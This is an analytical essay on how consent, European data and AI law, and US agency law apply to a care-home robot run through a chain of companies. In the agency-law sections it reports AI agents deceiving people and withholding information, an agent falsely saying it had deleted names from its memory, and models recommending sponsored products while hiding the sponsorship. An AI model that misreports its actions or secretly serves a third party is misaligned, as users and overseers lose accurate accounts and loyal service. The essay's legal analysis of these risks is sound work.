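Even free and well-informed consent may not survive the journey to the machine that finally acts. Haklidir calls this *consent chain degradation*, meaning that consent becomes less specific, less valid and less suited to the situation as one autonomous machine passes a task to another. In Haklidir's notation, the consent left after handover number *i* is

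C_i = f_i(C_{i−1}, δ_i, ε_i)

Here C_{i−1} is the consent before the handover, δ_i is the gap between the intended meaning of the sending machine's message and the receiving machine's interpretation of it, and ε_i covers changes in the surroundings since the person agreed. The function f_i is whatever the machine does with these inputs. The equation organises the problem, but nobody can calculate with it until an engineer specifies f_i for a particular system.

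Haklidir lists four properties that set the problem apart from consent given to ordinary software:

- **Physical irreversibility.** Nobody can take back a surgical cut or a swallowed tablet.
- **Temporal decay.** A patient may change her mind between agreeing and the robot's action, and a longer chain gives her more time to do so.
- **Contextual opacity.** Context gets lost along the chain, as it did with the two blue blankets. The resident's rule about women helpers might never reach the contractor.
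- **Scope ambiguity.** Small, reasonable interpretations add up. A householder asks for the house to be kept tidy, one robot tells another to clean the kitchen, and a delivery robot ends up throwing away food.

The proposed remedy begins with a written record of each consent. It lists the person, the permitted actions, the permitted rooms or parts of the body, the start and end times, anything they have ruled out, and whether the robot may pass the permission on. That last entry is 0 (no) unless someone deliberately sets it to 1 (yes).

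A tracker then logs every handover and measures "scope creep", the share of a machine's assumed permissions that the person never gave. If the last robot in a chain treats ten actions as permitted but the person originally consented to only eight of them, the scope creep is 0.2.

Finally, the system works out a risk score before the robot acts:

Γ = α·IR + β·Δt + γ·D + λ·A

Each of the four quantities runs from 0 to 1, and the weights α, β, γ and λ add up to 1, so Γ also lies between 0 and 1. If Γ exceeds a threshold, the system has to ask the person again or bring in a human to check.

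Haklidir works through a case in which a patient agrees to let a robot nurse help with "daily care". The robot nurse passes the delivery of her medicine to a pharmacy robot, which has a bedside robot give it to her. By then, three hours have passed since she agreed.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR | How hard the action is to undo | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.240 |
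| Δt | Time since consent, as a share of the longest it stays valid | 3 of 8 hours = 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| D | Depth of delegation, as a share of the maximum | 3 of 5 = 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.120 |
| A | Ambiguity of what she agreed to | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.060 |
| **Γ** | | | | **0.495** |

The threshold is 0.45, so the bedside robot must ask before it gives her the tablet. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot can do that without asking.

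The depth of 3 is questionable, because three robots are involved but the task changes hands only twice. With two handovers, D falls to 0.4, its contribution to 0.080 and the total to 0.455, which is only 0.005 above the level at which the robot must ask. At that depth, the robot would give a patient her tablet without asking if she had agreed less than 2 hours and 48 minutes earlier. At Haklidir's depth of 3, it would still do so if she had agreed less than 72 minutes earlier. A patient who agreed to "daily care" an hour ago has no better idea that a robot is about to medicate her than one who agreed three hours ago, so the score seems to give the wrong answer in an ordinary case.

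The scheme's simple yes-or-no rules would catch the mistake, and they look more useful than the arithmetic. Medication is not among the actions in the patient's record, and nothing in the example indicates that she allowed the nurse to pass her permission on. If the default is no, the chain should have stopped at the first handover, before any scoring. Haklidir also requires fresh consent for irreversible acts, whatever the value of Γ.

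Haklidir acknowledges that the weights and the threshold are illustrative. Setting them properly would take expert judgement and records of real use. The scheme is a proposal with no prototype or trial. It also has no method yet for passing a withdrawal of consent down the chain, so a patient who says "stop" to the first robot may not stop the third.

Another gap is that IR measures physical actions, and sending video from a camera moves nothing in the room. The resident still cannot make an operator forget what he has seen. The score probably would not protect her, but the record could if it ruled out remote viewing.

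### Unseen recipients in European data law

Haklidir compared four European laws, including the Product Liability Directive, and found that none deals with consent passed between machines. The GDPR is still quite useful for a camera feed, because it imposes duties on the companies that handle personal data.

A *controller* decides why and how to use the data, and a *processor* handles data on a controller's behalf. Consent is informed only if the person knows at least who the controller is, what data it wants and why, and that she can withdraw consent. If several controllers rely on the same consent, the request must name them all. The request need not name processors, but the controller must identify the recipients of the data, or at least the kinds of recipient, in its wider privacy information.

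Companies can also be *joint controllers*. The best-known case on embedded technology is Fashion ID, which the Court of Justice of the European Union summarised in *The operator of a website that features a Facebook ‘Like’ button* (2019). Fashion ID, a German clothing retailer, put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button apparently sent visitors' data to Facebook without their knowledge, even if they never clicked it and had no Facebook account. A consumer association sued the retailer.

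The Court held that Fashion ID could be a joint controller with Facebook for collecting the data and sending them on. The retailer had embedded the button to get more publicity for its goods, and Facebook could use the data commercially. Fashion ID therefore had to tell visitors, when it collected the data, who it was and why it was collecting them. If it relied on consent, it had to get that consent beforehand. But the retailer was not, in principle, responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it seemed to have no say in that.

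The Court was interpreting a 1995 directive that the GDPR has since replaced, and it left the final findings of fact to a German court. Its division of responsibility still carries over well to robots. A business that installs another company's technology is responsible for letting data flow to that company, even if the business never sees the data.

People can also find out who has received their data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that anyone who asks a data controller for this information is entitled to the recipients' actual names. The controller may give only the categories of recipient if it cannot yet identify the recipients, or if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The right is useful mainly to people who already suspect that their data have been shared.

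### The camera feed in the resident's room

If the care home is in the European Union, it is a controller, because it chose to use a robot with remote help. A contractor that watches the video only to guide the arm, on the home's instructions, is probably its processor. The home then has to explain the camera to the resident, including what it is for and what kinds of company receive the video. It has to name the contractor if she asks.

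If the orchestration company also keeps the video to train its software, it has a purpose of its own, as Facebook did. If the home accepted this in return for a lower rent, Fashion ID suggests that the home and the company are joint controllers for collecting and sending the video, while the company alone is responsible for the training. The case would be harder if the home knew nothing about the recording, because it could hardly have decided on the purpose.

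Training and lifting are separate purposes, so a request for consent must let the resident refuse the first and still get the second. A single box marked "I agree to the use of cameras" would not give the resident that choice.

Consent is only one of the GDPR's lawful grounds, however. The home might rely on a legitimate interest or on the need to provide care, though stricter conditions would apply because the video reveals information about her health. It could then lawfully stream the lift without her consent. It would still have to tell her, and send only what the task requires. For example, an operator who needs to see where her arm is may not need to see her face.

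In the original event, then, the resident has consented to the lift and to the home's ordinary contract terms, but not to the feed, and the page about cameras cannot change that. The home may have another lawful ground for the feed, but if nobody explained the feed to her, the home has failed in its duty to inform her, whichever ground it chooses.

### Visitors and people with dementia

The camera may also show a room-mate or a visiting daughter. Sarathy and colleagues prefer the word "interactant" to "user" because robots affect many people who never chose to use them. The home cannot treat a resident's consent as consent from her daughter. For the same reason, the owner of a household robot who approves a remote session in an app has not obtained a guest's consent.

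A case about ticket inspectors in Stockholm shows what information the home owes these visitors. The inspectors wore body cameras that recorded images and sound throughout their shifts and overwrote the recordings unless someone saved them (Pingen, 2026, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*). The ruling, published on EUR-Lex, applies the GDPR's rules for data collected directly from a person. These are stricter about timing than the rules for data obtained elsewhere, so passengers must get certain information immediately. The most important points can go on a warning sign, with the rest somewhere easy to find (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, *GDPR*, press release). A robot's camera is a close parallel, but a sign saying only "camera in use" wouldn't tell visitors that a person is watching from another building.

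A resident whose dementia has left her unable to decide about her care cannot give valid consent, so a smile or a nod from her may not count as permission. Presumed consent could cover a robot that catches her as she falls, but it is a poor basis for lifting her every morning, when there is time to arrange a proper decision. Someone with legal authority to decide for her may have to make that decision.

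Haklidir's scheme does not yet provide for a resident who cannot answer. Its record has a place for one consenting human, and it classes physical contact with a vulnerable person as irreversible, so the robot needs fresh consent for every lift. If it followed the scheme literally, it would have to leave that resident in bed. A workable version would need to let a guardian, or a nurse in the room, decide.

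People who have the capacity to consent can also be vulnerable. Berzuk and colleagues cite DiPaola and Calo's argument that design can make people vulnerable who otherwise would not be. For example, a resident with a clear mind may agree to a camera because she has grown fond of the robot and does not want to disappoint it.

### What the AI Act makes a robot disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which contains its main transparency duties, has applied since 2 August 2026. A reform known as the Digital Omnibus postponed various other requirements to December 2027, as Massa, Grech and Scicluna report, and rules for some AI-equipped products to August 2028, but Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* describes Article 50 as largely untouched. The only grace period concerned machine-readable marks on content from older AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations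 under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and it ended on 2 December 2026. Four duties now apply:

- Providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI.
- Providers must mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can read.
- Deployers must tell people when they use AI to recognise emotions or to sort people by biometric features.
- Deployers must label deepfakes, and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

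The first duty matters most for the care home's robot, and it falls on the company that supplies the AI system under its own name. The article requires disclosing only that the person is dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that AI agents should also disclose the person they act for. *EU AI Act Update*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, treats this as a requirement, but the guidelines are not binding and the Court of Justice may read the article more narrowly.

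Even on the Commission's reading, the robot would have to name the care home but could leave out everyone else. The guidelines exclude background calls between machines whose results are not meant to reach a person. The stock query to the laundry firm would therefore need no separate notice, and the guidelines do not require the robot to name the laboratory that developed its model.

There is an exception where it is obvious that the person is dealing with AI, and visible mechanical parts help make it obvious. But the Commission does not let providers rely on this exception where the likely audience includes elderly people or people with cognitive disabilities. The home's robot must therefore state that it is an AI system, probably more than once. Calling itself an "assistant" is not enough, and neither is a line in the home's terms and conditions.

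Article 50 has no matching duty to disclose a human operator behind what appears to be an AI. When the operator guides the lift, "I am an AI system" still accurately describes the voice the resident hears, but she may take it to mean that no person is watching. The Commission notes that data protection and consumer law still impose their own duties to inform, and the resident depends on those duties here.

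### Would full disclosure swamp people?

A robot that did 20 jobs a day, with three handovers in each, could ask a resident for permission 60 times a day. She would soon agree to everything without listening. Haklidir warns of this "consent fatigue", and the Commission has a similar worry that people stop seeing notices that appear too often. Consent fatigue is a good reason not to ask for permission at every handover, but a weaker reason to keep the handovers secret, because people can have access to information without having to respond to it.

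A layered notice puts the most important fact first and the details elsewhere, as the warning sign does in the Stockholm case. The robot could show a light and announce that a remote helper can see through its camera, while a leaflet lists the companies and explains what each one does. This works for a camera feed because the main fact is short. It works less well for a chain of suppliers, because nobody can tell beforehand which of the five companies will matter.

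Another reply is that the robot should ask again only before acts that are hard to undo. Sarathy and colleagues agree that a care robot should not need approval for every motor movement. In a care home the robot would still ask often, because Haklidir's always-ask category includes physical contact with vulnerable people. These questions may be less of a burden than they seem, since good carers ask "Ready?" before they lift someone, and a robot can do the same without listing its suppliers.

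Some protections should not depend on consent. Under the GDPR, a company may not collect data it does not need for its stated purpose, even if a person consents. Berzuk and colleagues cite negligence law, under which a drinks manufacturer owes its customers a safe product even without an agreement between them, and a bar must take steps to protect the customers it profits from serving. Sarathy and colleagues add that consent is no defence to certain crimes. A regulator could likewise forbid care homes to stream from bathrooms, or to let suppliers train software on video of intimate care, even if a resident has consented.

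Such limits protect people who cannot understand a notice, but they also take choices away from people who can. A resident might rather have a remote operator help her in the bathroom than wait a long time for staff. A fixed ban is therefore much easier to justify for training, which does little for her, than for help she wants and could not otherwise get in time.

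## Can a robot be an agent in law, and who would its principal be?

When a care home sends an assistant to buy pillows, the home has to pay for them, even though the shop dealt only with the assistant. This follows from the law of agency, which determines when one person's acts bind another. A robot that orders pillows cannot be an agent in law, although it seems to do the assistant's job and the software industry already calls such systems "agents". The home's duty to pay for the robot's order must therefore have another basis.

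### What makes someone an agent

In the United States, agency is mainly common law, which judges develop case by case. Courts often rely on a summary of it, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Its first section defines agency as a relationship between a *principal* and an agent, here called a *legal agent* to avoid confusion with software. The relationship is "fiduciary", meaning that the legal agent must put the principal's interests first. It has four elements:

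- **Two persons.** A person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties, including a company or a government.
- **Assent on both sides.** The principal must show that she wants the legal agent to act for her, and the legal agent must agree. They need no written contract, and the work can be unpaid.
- **Action on the principal's behalf.** Someone who merely sells her goods is acting for himself.
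- **Control.** The principal keeps the right to judge the work, give instructions and end the relationship.

A principal can control an agent without directing every step. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over a $75 postal service. The boss never approved the price, but the choice was reasonable, so it was probably within the assistant's authority.

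Paying for someone's work and hoping to profit from it do not amount to control. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* illustrates this with *Batzel v. Smith*, a case about a website that published an email accusing a woman of owning looted paintings. She sued the website's operator and its commercial sponsor, which had given the operator $8,000. All the judges agreed that the sponsor was not liable for the operator's conduct, because the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control what the website published. Many of the companies behind a robot similarly profit from it without any right to direct one another.

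### Why a robot is an instrument

A robot fails the first element because it cannot own money, owe a debt or be a defendant. It fails the second because, as Desai and Riedl point out, software cannot consent to a relationship with a human; someone builds it and sets it running. A robot does seem to work on someone's behalf and under someone's control, which is probably why people so readily call it an "agent".

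DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the Restatement as its reporter, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. The Restatement's commentary takes the same approach to animals. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, describes one of its illustrations, in which a dog has learned to fetch beer from a liquor store and the shopkeeper charges each purchase to the owner's tab. The dog is not the owner's legal agent, however well it does this.

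American legislation on electronic transactions fits this view, although it uses the term "electronic agent". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states, defines the term as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to a message, without human review. The act's definition of "person" leaves electronic agents out, and the official commentary calls them machines and tools. According to DeMott, the federal statute on electronic signatures has the same effect.

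Under this classification, the home cannot use a defense available to employers. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, but not for those they commit on a "frolic" of their own. If a human assistant at the home borrows the van for a day at the beach and hits a cyclist, the home may not have to pay. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is nothing like that employee, even if neither its designer nor its user foresaw the malfunction. So if the robot orders 200 pillows instead of 20, the home cannot disown the order by arguing that the robot acted on its own.

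A tool's owner does not answer for everything the tool does, so the home may still have other defences, for instance if the supplier must have realised the order was a mistake.

Treating the robot as an instrument can also make it harder for a victim to get compensation. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer was careful. This *vicarious liability* applies to employees, who are legal agents and therefore persons. A resident injured by a careless human assistant can use this rule against the home. If a robot injures her, she cannot treat it as the careless employee, so she has to show that a person or company was careless or that a product was defective.

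DeMott's conclusion that a robot is an instrument depends on the robot having no legal rights or duties. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, objects that it is no longer accurate to describe AI agents as programmed machines, because they can already deceive people and strategically withhold information. Kolt is right about the technology, and AI agents, unlike fax machines, can also choose whom to contact. But becoming less predictable does not give a robot rights or duties. Unpredictability matters more later, when a victim has to prove that somebody should have foreseen what the robot would do.

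### Whose instrument is a shared robot?

DeMott's rule assigns a program to "the person who uses it". A fax machine usually has one obvious user, but several companies at once shape what the care home's robot does. Although the control element was written for relationships between persons, its three parts also help show who is using a tool.

The **care home** decides which residents the robot helps and with what, and it can end the rental. It can judge results, such as whether the blanket arrived, but may be unable to find out why the robot chose a particular route or product. It cannot rewrite the orchestration company's instructions or retrain the language model.

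The **orchestration company** has more technical control than the home, because it can change how every robot plans its work, study the logs and cut off the service. But it does not decide that a particular resident needs a blanket, and the robot fetches one as part of the home's business.

The **model laboratory** influenced the robot's replies through training, and it might withdraw the model. But it gives no instructions about this resident and may not know that the home exists, so it is more like the manufacturer of a tool than its user.

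The **resident** can ask the robot for a blanket and tell it to stop. She uses the robot in the everyday sense, as a hotel guest uses a lift, but the lift is not the guest's instrument. The resident's position changes if the robot buys something for her on her instructions and with her money.

The care home is therefore the best candidate for most of the robot's ordinary work, but the answer can differ from one act to another. An orchestration company that keeps video of the robot lifting someone, for use in training, is using the robot's camera while the home is using its arms. The instrument view allows a shared machine to have more than one user.

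### Subagents and coprincipals

Agency law has long dealt with chains of people. The American Law Institute defines a *subagent* as a person whom a legal agent appoints to do work that the legal agent has agreed to do for the principal. The subagent acts for both, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Suppose the orchestration company agrees to buy supplies for the home, under the home's direction, and appoints a purchasing firm to place the orders. If the firm carelessly pays too much, the home can hold the orchestration company responsible without working out what went wrong inside the firm.

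*Coprincipals* are two or more persons who appoint one legal agent to act for them in the same matter. For example, the home and a resident's daughter might jointly ask the purchasing firm to find a special bed. The five companies behind the robot do not become coprincipals just by influencing the same robot. They would have to appoint a legal agent together, and a robot cannot be one.

Kolt applies these ideas to AI agents that create other AI agents, as an early system called AutoGPT could. Agency law normally lets a legal agent appoint a subagent in only two situations. The legal agent may reasonably believe, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal agrees. Or there may be an emergency in which the legal agent has to protect the principal's interests and cannot get in touch. Kolt thinks this rule could be adapted for AI agents but leaves several questions open:

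- May an AI agent recruit a human, such as an online worker?
- Must the new helper report to the human principal, or only to the AI agent that recruited it?
- Whose side should it take if their interests conflict?

The first question already arises at the care home, where the orchestrator calls in a remote operator when the robot gets stuck. Kolt's adapted rule would be a sensible setting for the orchestrator, which could then call an operator only if the home had agreed beforehand, or if a resident was in danger and no manager could be reached.

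Following such a rule would not make the software a legal agent. If one program starts ten others, all eleven are tools in law, and the first has not appointed the others as its agents. Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) shows why that can leave a victim without a remedy. In its example, a user asks an AI agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot starts a team of "ScraperBots" that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The programs cannot be sued. The user gave a general and apparently lawful instruction, and direct liability for copyright infringement requires a deliberate act of copying. The developer can reply that it supplies a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

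A court could know exactly whose tools the ScraperBots were and still hold nobody liable. The problem is less severe for an unwanted order of pillows, because a supplier seeking payment does not have to prove intent to harm. In both cases, calling the software an instrument only helps the claimant identify who might be liable.

### Should agency law govern software at all?

Scholars disagree about how to fill this gap. One practical way to compare their proposals is to ask whom a claimant could sue under each.

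Desai and Riedl would use agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid" and not as a set of rules for software. Human agents stay within their authority partly because they fear losing their pay or being sued. Software has no such fears, so threatening it with penalties is pointless. They would have engineers design systems that prevent the problems agency law has identified, such as exceeding instructions or hiding the principal's identity.

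Desai and Riedl's main tool is the API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. An AI agent cannot buy anything unless the seller's system accepts the order, so the interface can enforce limits and require information about the buyer. They also want developers to train models to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, which they find missing from current computer science.

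This approach suits purchases well, because a limit of 20 pillows prevents a mistake that a lawsuit could only remedy afterwards. It helps less with a robot that lifts people, because no seller's system can reject a bad movement before it affects the resident.

Desai and Riedl also think software can be required to keep its principal informed, with "little room to disobey". Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, are more doubtful. They describe an AI agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the text of the current session. The two positions can be reconciled, because separate software can keep an accurate log of what an AI agent does even if the agent's own account is unreliable. A care home investigating an accident should therefore check the log before asking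 the robot what happened.

Desai and Riedl's approach doesn't give injured people anyone new to sue. It is meant to prevent disputes, and it leaves the remaining ones largely to existing law and the provider's terms of service, which Desai and Riedl expect to disclaim perfect operation. This may be acceptable to a business that buys pillows online, but it does little for the family of an injured resident.

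### Divided loyalty and shadow principals

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, thinks agency law can do more, but only if it accounts for developers. Lee calls them *shadow principals* because they have a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over an AI agent that purports to act for its user. Current doctrine cannot deal with them adequately, and Lee proposes adapting its existing tools. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, used the term slightly earlier and more broadly, to include platform providers and advertisers.

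There is good evidence that such influence can harm users. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 23 language models that made commercial recommendations. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. A human buyer who secretly took a commission from a seller would breach a duty to the principal. If the care home's robot picks expensive pillows because the orchestration company has a deal with their manufacturer, the home loses money as that principal would. But the robot owes the home no duty, and the company may deny ever agreeing to act for it.

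Removing all outside influence would be a mistake. Cheong and colleagues warn that an AI agent with undivided loyalty to its user might ignore its provider's safety limits. A care home would not want a robot that gave a resident extra tablets because she insisted. The law would need to distinguish a developer's safety rules from its commercial interests. Under the Restatement, a legal agent may act despite a conflict of interest if the principal consents after learning the material facts. An adapted version of this rule could let the orchestration company favour a pillow manufacturer only if the home knew about the deal and agreed to it.

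The developer is a useful defendant under Lee's theory because it is a legal person and often has money. Under present law, however, influence alone would not make it liable. The developer has far more power over an AI agent than the sponsor in *Batzel* had over the website, but it has not asked anyone to buy pillows on its behalf. A court or legislature would have to create a new duty and decide which developers owed it, since the robot's planning software, language model and movement controls may come from different companies.

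Cheong and colleagues go further, arguing that this "stack" of companies breaks the two-party model that agency law depends on. The model's trainer and host, the application developer, the tool suppliers and the user all shape what an AI agent does, and none of them alone fits the role of legal agent. The user may have no contract with most of the others.

For the two-party model, the presence of software in the chain is a greater problem than the number of parties. Human chains can be just as long, and Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that the law treats each link in them as a separate pair. The companies that run the software are still legal persons, and contracts connect many of them. The model can therefore apply between the orchestration company and the contractor, even though it cannot apply between the resident and the robot.

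Cheong and colleagues propose legislation for claims that contracts do not cover. American law already divides duties among investment advisers, brokers and the firms that hold clients' assets, and a statute could do the same for AI suppliers. Cheong and colleagues also suggest strict liability for certain harms, and presumptions against companies that control the evidence. These measures could give an injured resident a clear defendant once a legislature had decided who that should be.

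### Would legal personhood help?

A more radical solution is to make the machine a legal person. Powell notes that the Restatement's commentary classes programs as instruments "at present", which leaves room for change. On this view, an autonomous system can plan and cope with events that nobody anticipated, unlike the beer-fetching dog, which follows a routine in a familiar setting. Powell argues that this kind of independent judgement should be enough for personhood.

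The Restatement's test concerns rights and duties, so a company passes it without having a mind, while a cat fails even though it has purposes of its own. Making a robot more independent therefore does not bring it closer to passing. For a robot to pass, a legislature or court would have to decide that treating it as a person was useful.

Powell also describes an indirect route proposed by the law professor Shawn Bayern. Someone sets up a limited liability company as its only member, writes an operating agreement requiring the company to do whatever an AI system decides, and then withdraws. Under some American state laws, the company might continue without members. The company would be the legal person, with software making its decisions. State legislatures could end the practice by amending their company laws.

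Mukherjee and Chang review other versions. One would make an AI system a limited-liability entity that must carry insurance. Its human creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. The European Parliament recommended exploring a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not adopt the idea. Critics such as Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant fear that companies would shift their own responsibilities onto electronic persons. A robot cannot go to prison, and it may have no money except what its makers provide.

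If a robot were a legal person, a claimant would immediately have a defendant to sue, but might not get paid. A resident who lost $80,000 gains nothing by winning a case against a robot with no money. Compulsory insurance would solve that problem, but a legislature can require the care home or the maker to buy it without making the robot a person. Supporters of personhood therefore need to show some other benefit, and Powell, who appeals to autonomy, does not identify one for the victim.

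Mukherjee and Chang prefer to place responsibility on the people behind the machine. They would have courts examine what goals a system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as evidence of the intent, foresight and care of those who built and used it. A diagram of causes would then help a court divide the blame among developers, deployers and users.

Of all these proposals, this one is most directly aimed at finding someone to sue under existing law. One weakness is that an AI system may pursue a goal none of its makers intended, and its behaviour is then poor evidence of their intentions. The safeguards are probably better evidence, since people chose them. If the care home's robot had no way to stop lifting when it lost track of an arm, a court could ask which company decided this was acceptable.

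### Legal roles in the care home's chain

The companies behind a robot can be legal agents even though the robot cannot. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) applies this idea to AI systems that carry out transactions. The customer could be the principal, and the company providing the system could be the customer's agent. If that company exceeded its authority, a court could still ask whether the customer had *ratified* the transaction, which means accepting it afterwards. For example, a home that used all 200 pillows might have ratified the purchase.

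Whether a company is a legal agent or an ordinary supplier depends on the elements of agency, above all assent and control. Applied to the care home, they give the following roles:

| Who or what | Legal role | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, planning software and language model | Instruments | They cannot hold rights or owe duties |
| Care home | Usually the robot's user, and the principal of anyone who acts for it | It directs the robot's everyday work |
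| Orchestration company | The home's legal agent, or an independent supplier | Whether it agreed to act for the home and under its control |
| Contractor | A subagent, or an independent supplier | Whether a legal agent of the home appointed it, with authority to do so |
| Remote operator | The contractor's legal agent, if the contractor employs him | Whether the contractor may control how he works |
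| Maker, model laboratory and laundry firm | Usually independent suppliers | They provide goods or services without agreeing to act for the buyer |
| Resident | Usually a third party, but possibly a principal | Whether a person or company has agreed to act for her |

The roles of agent and principal depend on what the parties actually agreed. A company may also be bound by *apparent authority*, which protects an outsider who reasonably believed that the agent had authority to act for the company. Separate rules apply when the outsider didn't know the principal existed.

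The remote operator's legal status is the easiest to determine. If the contractor employs him and controls how he works, he is the contractor's legal agent, and the contractor is liable for his carelessness on the job. A resident who falls while he is guiding the robot's arm may therefore have an ordinary claim against the contractor as his employer, even though she saw only a machine.

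## When does a robot's promise bind the company behind it?

A company sometimes has to keep a promise that it told its representative not to make, usually because the representative had what agency law calls apparent authority. Actual authority doesn't bind the company in such a case, because it depends on what the company told the representative, which outsiders rarely see.

At the care home, a woman looking for a place for her father asks the robot what a stay costs. The robot says the home will waive its $400 admission fee if he moves in by the end of the month. He does, but the fee appears on his first bill. When she complains, the manager replies that the robot's instructions forbid it to offer discounts.

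### The elements of apparent authority

Sections 2.03 and 3.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement set four requirements:

- **A manifestation by the principal.** The company must have said or done something that signals authority. Giving someone a job that normally includes making such deals can be enough.
- **A belief in authority.** The outsider must actually think that the representative can make this deal for the company.
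- **Reasonableness.** A sensible person in the outsider's place could have thought the same.
- **A link between the two.** The belief must come from the company's signal, so a signal that the outsider discovers only after the deal is no help.

Because of the last requirement, a representative's claims about his own authority do not count. A stranger who says he buys pillows for the care home gains no power to buy them on its behalf, however persuasive he is, as DeMott notes. A robot telling a visitor "I am authorised to waive fees" does not help her case either.

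This rule is harder to apply to robots because the company's statements and the robot's own may come out of the same loudspeaker. If the manager wrote the greeting "I can help you with rooms and fees", the home has told every visitor something about the robot's job, just as a printed sign would. A sentence that the language model made up is different, because if it counted as the home's manifestation, any robot could acquire authority by claiming to have it. A visitor may therefore need to know who wrote which words, and the orchestration company probably holds those records.

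Apparent authority also helps people who cannot prove actual authority. DeMott suspects that some principals authorise a deal, regret it and then deny doing so. The home might have let the robot waive fees during a quiet month and changed the setting afterwards. A visitor who cannot inspect the settings can still describe the desk, the sign and the greeting as evidence that the robot appeared to have authority.

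### An email address and a singer's contract

In *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Recovery Express, Inc.* (2006), the District Court for Massachusetts had to decide how much authority an email address conveys. In August 2003, CSX received an email from Albert Arillotta, who wanted to buy old railcars for scrap. He wrote that he was from "interstate demolition and recovery express", and his address ended in recoveryexpress.com.

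Arillotta was a partner in Interstate Demolition. Recovery Express, a separate company, shared its office, telephones and email system with Interstate because two Recovery Express officers had a stake in Interstate. CSX let Arillotta have the railcars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. Interstate no longer existed by the time CSX sued, so CSX tried to make Recovery Express pay.

CSX lost without a trial. Before the deal, the only signal it had from Recovery was the email address. CSX had learned of the shared office and telephone number from Arillotta himself, so those facts did not count. An email address shows that a person has some connection with a company, but not what that person may do for it. If an address were proof of authority, the judge wrote, every employee "down to the night watchman" could sign the same contracts as the president. He thought CSX should have been wary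 of a badly written message from a stranger and could have asked for a purchase order.

A singer named Kidd won her suit against Thomas Edison's company. The company held "tone test" recitals to show how lifelike its phonograph was. A singer performed a song, and then the machine played the same song. Verdi Fuller, known as the general supervisor of the company's musical division, hired the singers. Kidd understood that she would earn $300 a week from 15 October to 1 April, even if the company found her no bookings. The company said it owed her only for the weeks when dealers had booked her. A jury awarded her the full $6,885.45, and the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the verdict in *Thomas A. Edison, Inc. v. Kidd* (1917).

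In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc* (1917), the company had told its agent, Fuller, about the limit on pay but had not told the singers he hired. Judge Learned Hand, in the District Court for the Southern District of New York, held that the company was bound anyway. Tone tests were new, but hiring singers for recitals was common, and a condition like this one was "unheard of". The company had also put Fuller in charge of everything the recitals required. Hand added that people appoint agents so that outsiders need not check each detail with the principal.

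The novelty of the technology made no difference in either case. Edison's company lost because it had given Fuller a recognisable job, and the terms he offered were normal for that job. Recovery Express won because it had told CSX nothing about Arillotta's job.

### What a logo or a counter conveys

The judge in *CSX* found no case in which a business card, company car or letterhead alone had created apparent authority. In one earlier case, even the use of a company's offices, telephones and receptionist had not been enough. But a card with the title "vice president" had supported a claim when its holder also led the negotiations. DeMott explains that a title, unlike a logo, indicates what kind of business a person may do for the company.

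Applied to the robot, these comparisons give roughly the following results. They are estimates, because the cases are about people.

| What the visitor notices | What the home has conveyed | Enough for a $400 waiver? |
|---|---|---|
| The home's name on the robot's chest | Some connection with the home | No |
| A uniform like the staff's | It does some kind of work here | No, unless the uniform shows a role such as "Admissions" |
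| The voice from the home's telephone line | Some connection with the home | Only if that line also handles fees |
| A place behind the reception desk | It deals with enquiries | Possibly, for routine matters |
| A sign reading "Ask me about rooms and fees" | Fees are part of its job | Probably |
| Earlier waivers that the home honoured | The home accepts such promises | Probably, if she knew about them |

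A logo on a robot is arguably better evidence than a logo on a card. Arillotta turned out to be working for another business, and CSX should have considered that possibility. A visitor has little reason to suspect that a robot with the home's name on it works for somebody else. But the logo only shows whose robot it is, and she still needs some sign that fees are part of its job.

### If the home stays silent or changes its mind

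A company that has given no signal may still be liable through *estoppel*, which stops it from denying what it allowed others to believe. Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, the company must have caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known about it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. The outsider must also have changed her position to her detriment. Suppose the robot has no desk or sign, but two families tell the manager that it is promising waivers, and she leaves it running. A third family that then gives up a place at another home could have a claim.

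Hand doubted that estoppel could explain most cases of this kind, because he thought it was a fiction to say that a principal had misled someone it had never communicated with. He thought a better explanation was that anyone who gives another person some discretion vouches, to some extent, for that person's reliability. This reasoning suits a language model fairly well, since the home chose a system that composes its own answers instead of a fixed list of replies.

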